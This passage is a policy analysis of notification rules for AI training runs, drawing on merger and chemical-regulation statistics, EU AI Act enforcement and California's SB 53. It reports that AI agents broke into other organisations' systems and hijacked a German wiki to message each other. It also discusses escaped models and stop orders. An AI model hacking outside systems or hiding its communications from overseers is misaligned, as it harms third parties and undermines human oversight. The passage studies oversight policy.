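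Limits on using an unreported model could cost its developer much more than a fine. Under a chemical rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Compliance*, a company breaks the law if it commercially uses a substance that it knew, or had reason to know, was made without the required notice. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from selling an unreported model, or using it to train another, until the developer had filed and the regulator had reviewed the model. The ban would also hurt customers who depend on the model, so a drafter might exempt existing customers. It would do little if the developer had already published the weights.

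After a violation, the regulator could also require the developer to report runs that would normally be exempt. Edwards must now tell the FTC at least 30 days before buying any US company in the same part of the heart-valve market, even if the deal is too small to need a merger filing. Similarly, a developer that hid a run could have to spend five years reporting every run above a tenth of the usual threshold.

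Heavy penalties need an exception for honest mistakes, especially since two reasonable estimates of training compute can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The merger agencies' leniency toward such mistakes is a good model. An AI rule could waive the fine for a developer's first mistake if the developer reports it before the regulator asks and corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

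## Whether notification leads to intervention

Detection and fines can make companies file, but a filing helps only if it changes what happens next. Notification has led to meaningful intervention if a regulator or court stops the activity, the regulator allows it only on conditions, the company changes it, or the company drops the plan because a regulator would see it. A meeting or a request for documents doesn't count unless one of these follows.

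Plans dropped because of a notice rule are hard to count. A board that decides against buying a rival after a warning from its lawyers files nothing, and a company that abandons an announced plan may have run out of money. A low count of interventions is therefore ambiguous. If a notice rule deterred every harmful plan, the regulator would see only harmless ones and never need to act, so its statistics would look the same as under a rule that did nothing. The best way to tell the two apart is to see what companies do when the duty to notify disappears, as Wollmann did with the merger threshold.

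### From merger filing to court

The FTC report for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, gives the number of deals at each stage of review.

| Stage | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reported the deal | 2,006 | – |
| The agencies could have issued a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| One agency opened an investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| An agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
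| An agency took enforcement action | 16 | 0.8% |

The agencies first announced these 16 actions that year, so some of the companies had probably filed the year before. The agencies also acted against two deals that nobody had reported. Of the 18 actions, five went to court and five ended in settlements. The companies abandoned four deals and restructured another four after an agency objected.

A lawsuit can change a deal even if it fails. The FTC lost its case to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of GTCR's competing coatings business.

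Edwards Lifesciences offers a rare comparison between an unreported deal and a reported one. Its unreported purchase of JC Medical went through. When it tried to buy JC Medical's competitor JenaValve for $945 million, the FTC sued, and the companies abandoned the deal after a judge issued a preliminary injunction. The comparison is imperfect because the JenaValve deal was more harmful once Edwards owned JC Medical.

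None of the 61 deals worth between $100 million and $150 million drew a second request, while four of the 19 above $10 billion did. Wollmann's study found that mergers between competitors increased among deals that Congress had exempted from reporting. The deals just above the threshold may therefore look harmless partly because companies have to report them, which is a reason for caution about raising it.

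The number of second requests depends only loosely on the number of filings. In fiscal 2021, eligible deals more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The extra deals may have been unusually safe, or the agencies may not have had the staff to investigate more of them.

The law firm Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) counts 16 enforcement actions that the agencies announced in 2025. The agencies had opened an average of more than 52 second-request investigations a year between fiscal 2021 and 2024. According to Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement*, investigations most often end without any agency statement. Some of the deals in those investigations may have changed or collapsed, so 0.8% is probably a low estimate of how often a filing affects a deal.

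An average chance of 0.8% wouldn't deter anyone. Suppose a merger would earn the buyer $20 million if it went through and cost $5 million in fees if an agency stopped it. With q as the chance of being stopped, the buyer expects to gain as long as

(1 − q) × 20 > q × 5,

which holds until q reaches 80%. But companies don't face the average chance. A lawyer could have told a dialysis chain in advance that the FTC would almost certainly object to a reportable deal that left a local market with one or two owners. Merger notification deters because companies can predict which deals will fail.

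### New chemicals before and after 2016

Before 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA did not respond. In about 80% of cases, the agency "dropped" the chemical from further review without making a risk determination and let it go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The agency didn't have to publish its reasons, which *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* says made the outcomes "a veritable mystery to outsiders".

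The table shows how the EPA's reviews have ended since the Lautenberg Act of June 2016, which required a finding on every notice.

| Outcome | June 2016 to April 2025 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 (34%) | 267 (66%) | 20 (14%) |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 (44%) | 79 (20%) | 86 (59%) |
| Not allowed, at least until more testing | 23 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 0 |
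| Withdrawn by the company | 466 (21%) | 54 (13%) | 39 (27%) |
| Total | 2,267 | 402 | 145 |

The EPA has restricted or blocked 45% of the chemicals whose reviews have ended. Before the reform, the share can't have been much above 20%, because the agency made no determination on the rest. Part of the increase may reflect missing data more than known danger, since the law requires the EPA to issue an order when it lacks the information to judge a chemical. Some restrictions are also modest, such as a requirement to wear gloves. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a company may withdraw when it expects a restriction or when it loses interest in the product.

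The EPA rarely blocks a chemical outright. Ten of the 23 blocking orders date from fiscal 2024, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those in March 2024. The nine concerned Inhance, which had treated plastic containers with fluorine for decades, and the court ruled that the EPA couldn't regulate such an old process as a new use. The agency refuses exemptions more often, denying 358 of the 2,499 requests it completed over the same period (14%), though a refused company can still file a full notice.

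Under one statute, the share of chemicals cleared without restrictions fell from 66% to 14% in four years. The law's wording allows such a shift because the EPA can clear a chemical that is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" but must restrict one that "may present" such a risk, and many chemicals could fit either description. Engler (2026), testifying for an industry coalition in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, blames much of the trouble with reviews on such ambiguities, including how certain the agency must be.

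The Environmental Defense Fund and other environmental groups objected that in the years around 2019 the EPA cleared chemicals by assuming that workers would wear protective equipment. They also objected that it relied on general rules about future uses when it should have issued an order binding the company. Industry complains about the low clearance rate since 2019, but these groups see the high rate that year as the failure.

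Both sides can also cite the drop in notices, from 450 in fiscal 2017 to 192 in fiscal 2024. Companies may have stopped proposing chemicals they expected the EPA to restrict, as Congress would have wanted. They may also have given up on harmless ones because of the delay, or taken them to other countries.

On 1 April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices under review, each subject to a 90-day limit. At its pace over the previous six months, the agency would have needed about three years to finish them, even if no new ones had arrived. Companies were responsible for some of the delay, since in 136 of the cases the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

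The Trump administration has made faster reviews a priority but had made little progress by mid-2026. In fiscal 2025 the EPA received 154 premanufacture notices and completed 135, down from 165 the year before, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The agency worked hard on the backlog of low-volume exemptions that year, but the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, complains that of the two routes to market "only one is moving". On 1 June 2026 the backlog of notices and exemption requests was 571 (Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026)), about the same as the 564 fourteen months earlier.

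Two draft bills in Congress would speed up reviews of some chemicals and limit how often the EPA can pause review deadlines, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The House draft would also let the agency use general rules about new uses instead of orders, which is close to the practice environmental groups objected to around 2019. Beveridge & Diamond report that, as of June, nobody had formally introduced either draft.

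### What the EU has done with its AI notices

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had to notify the European Commission of their largest models, but the Commission couldn't yet fine them or demand access. It says it received information that year and held technical dialogues with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. If a provider changed its practices as a result, that would count as an intervention, but the Commission gives no example. It also doesn't appear to have published how many notices it received.

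The Commission's access to models that year depended on the companies. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Access to Anthropic's Mythos model was less straightforward. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

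Since then the Commission has acted mainly in response to events. On 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. By then providers had been required to notify for almost a year.

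The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking about security, outside evaluation and other topics, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies over the break-ins.

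On 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the Commission hasn't publicly restricted a model or fined anyone under these rules.

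The Commission may struggle to intervene in these cases. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission can restrict the availability of a model on the market or recall it, but its listed powers don't include stopping a training run. It can also require a provider to reduce risks, and it might try to use that power during training, though nobody has tested this.

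OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a disused German wiki that its agents took over and used to send each other messages. The incident happened in the spring. The Act requires reports without undue delay, but Regnier wouldn't say when this one arrived (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

### Complaints and a subpoena in California

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't applied the extra safeguards against a model acting on its own that its framework called for at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and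 that the safeguards were only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it has no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The September complaint is simpler and concerns missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to give each model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Its reports on its next three releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that a different framework guides its main safety work. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's objection that this other framework doesn't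 assess loss of control. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball traces the investigation to the Hugging Face attack, not to the Midas Project's complaints. The day before the subpoena, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations affected by its models' behaviour. The state has since sued the company.

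| Action | What prompted it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU compliance dialogues, from August 2025 | The Act's duties, including notification | No change in any provider's practices made public |
| EU talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | The companies' own disclosures | Talks only |
| EU requests for information, from August 2026 | The start of enforcement powers and, for these two companies, the break-ins | Commission assessing replies |
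| Midas Project complaints, February and September 2026 | Documents that OpenAI had published | No announced penalty |
| California's subpoena and lawsuit | The Hugging Face attack | Lawsuit pending |

Apart from the dialogues, none of these actions is known to have started with a notice about a training run. This probably understates the effect of notices, since journalists hear about break-ins but not about quiet conversations between a provider and the AI Office. The office may also have learned from notices whom to question. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions in August. A provider usually enters that category by notifying the office.

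### Federal reviews, the FRONTIER Act and shutdown powers

The US government has been building a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. In late July 2026 it was close to a final version, but it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether developers could really refuse (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). That autumn, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits. These commitments aren't binding either, and OpenAI's head of global affairs said the companies would have to make them more specific. A voluntary review can uncover a dangerous ability before the public gets access, but it comes after training, and the developer can release the model whatever the review finds.

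The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make some of this compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a system of published safety frameworks, incident reports that state attorneys general could choose to receive, and licensed verifiers who would continuously check the largest developers. A verifier working inside a company could learn of a risky run earlier and in more detail than an official reading a form. But the company would still decide whether to continue the run unless the verifier's findings could stop it.

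In November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations that included a state power to order an emergency shutdown, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) presents as a way to halt dangerous releases. The legislature hasn't acted on it. The proposal would leave California with the opposite problem to the EU's, because the state could halt a model but, without advance notice of training, would usually learn of the danger only from an incident report or the news. A shutdown order also can't stop a model whose weights are already public.

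The legislature would have to decide whether a stop order covers training and internal use or only release, what standard of proof it requires, and how long it lasts. One workable design would let the state halt a model or a run for 14 days, or longer if a judge extended the order. As in merger law, the state would have to persuade a court, but it could halt the model or run first because an escaped model can do damage within hours.

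### Is notice without a power to stop just paperwork?

Critics argue that notification changes nothing if nobody can act on it. Supporters reply that the regulator learns about the industry from the notices and that companies behave better when they know someone is watching.

The evidence suggests that notification gives regulators useful knowledge, as its supporters claim. The FTC discovered Edwards's unreported purchase while reviewing a separate deal. Merger filings also let economists measure what happened when the threshold rose. A regulator with several years of training notices could similarly use their figures, instead of Epoch's estimates, to set its threshold. Notices can be useful in these ways even if the regulator never stops a run.

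The evidence on deterrence is weaker than supporters suggest. Wollmann's study covers merger filings, which go to agencies that can sue, so it doesn't show that a notice deters when no lawsuit can follow. The closest test in AI is California's requirement to publish a safety framework, which OpenAI has met. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI departed from its published framework in February and again after rewriting it, so neither publicity nor the threat of a small fine changed its behaviour. OpenAI disputes both claims, and no court has ruled on them.

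Notification can lead to intervention even when the regulator has no veto, so the critics are wrong if they mean that only a veto matters. US merger agencies win changes without a veto because a company facing a lawsuit has to wait, pay lawyers and risk losing the deal. Regulators also don't always use the powers they have. Before 2016 the EPA could restrict a chemical, but it made no finding on four out of five notices. A notification rule for training runs therefore needs a credible way to stop a run, even if a court makes the decision, and enough time and staff to use it.

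### Four differences between the systems

| | Mergers | Chemicals before 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 | EU AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Deal may substantially lessen competition | EPA must show a possible unreasonable risk in order to act | EPA must find risk unlikely in order to clear | Breach of a duty, or serious concern about systemic risk |
| If the regulator is silent | The deal closes | Production starts | Production waits | Training continues |
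| Capacity | 41 second requests for 2,006 deals | Findings on about 20% of notices | 135 notices completed for 154 received (fiscal 2025) | 36 evaluation staff when powers began |
| Time to act | 30 days, longer after a second request | 90 days, up to 180 | 90 days, up to 180; often exceeded | No waiting period |

The default matters most when regulators are short of staff. Staff shortages at the EPA let chemicals onto the market before 2016 but have kept them off since. The 2016 reform changed both the default and the legal standard, so the figures can't show how much each contributed to the rise in restrictions. In the EU, a staff shortage at the AI Office would let training continue.

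The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the EU was adding 38 more to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Together, they would provide about two people for each of the 32 new models that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2026, and the same staff must also supervise all earlier models.

AI law is furthest behind merger law on the legal standard for intervening. Merger lawyers can draw on decades of decisions to predict which deals will be blocked, but no statute or court has described a training run that a regulator should stop. Developers therefore can't avoid such runs in advance, whereas much of the effect of merger notification seems to come from companies avoiding deals they expect to be blocked. Test scores don't exist before training, so a drafter would have to choose grounds for stopping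 a run that an official can check at that stage. Three are practical now: the developer's security is too weak to protect the weights, its filing is false or incomplete, or it hasn't explained an escape by one of its earlier models.

A statute could then copy the second request. Most developers would file a notification and continue training. The regulator could order a pause only on one of the listed grounds, and a court could lift the pause. If the AI Office used this power on one in ten of the 32 models, about three developers a year would have to wait, and the office could concentrate its staff on them.
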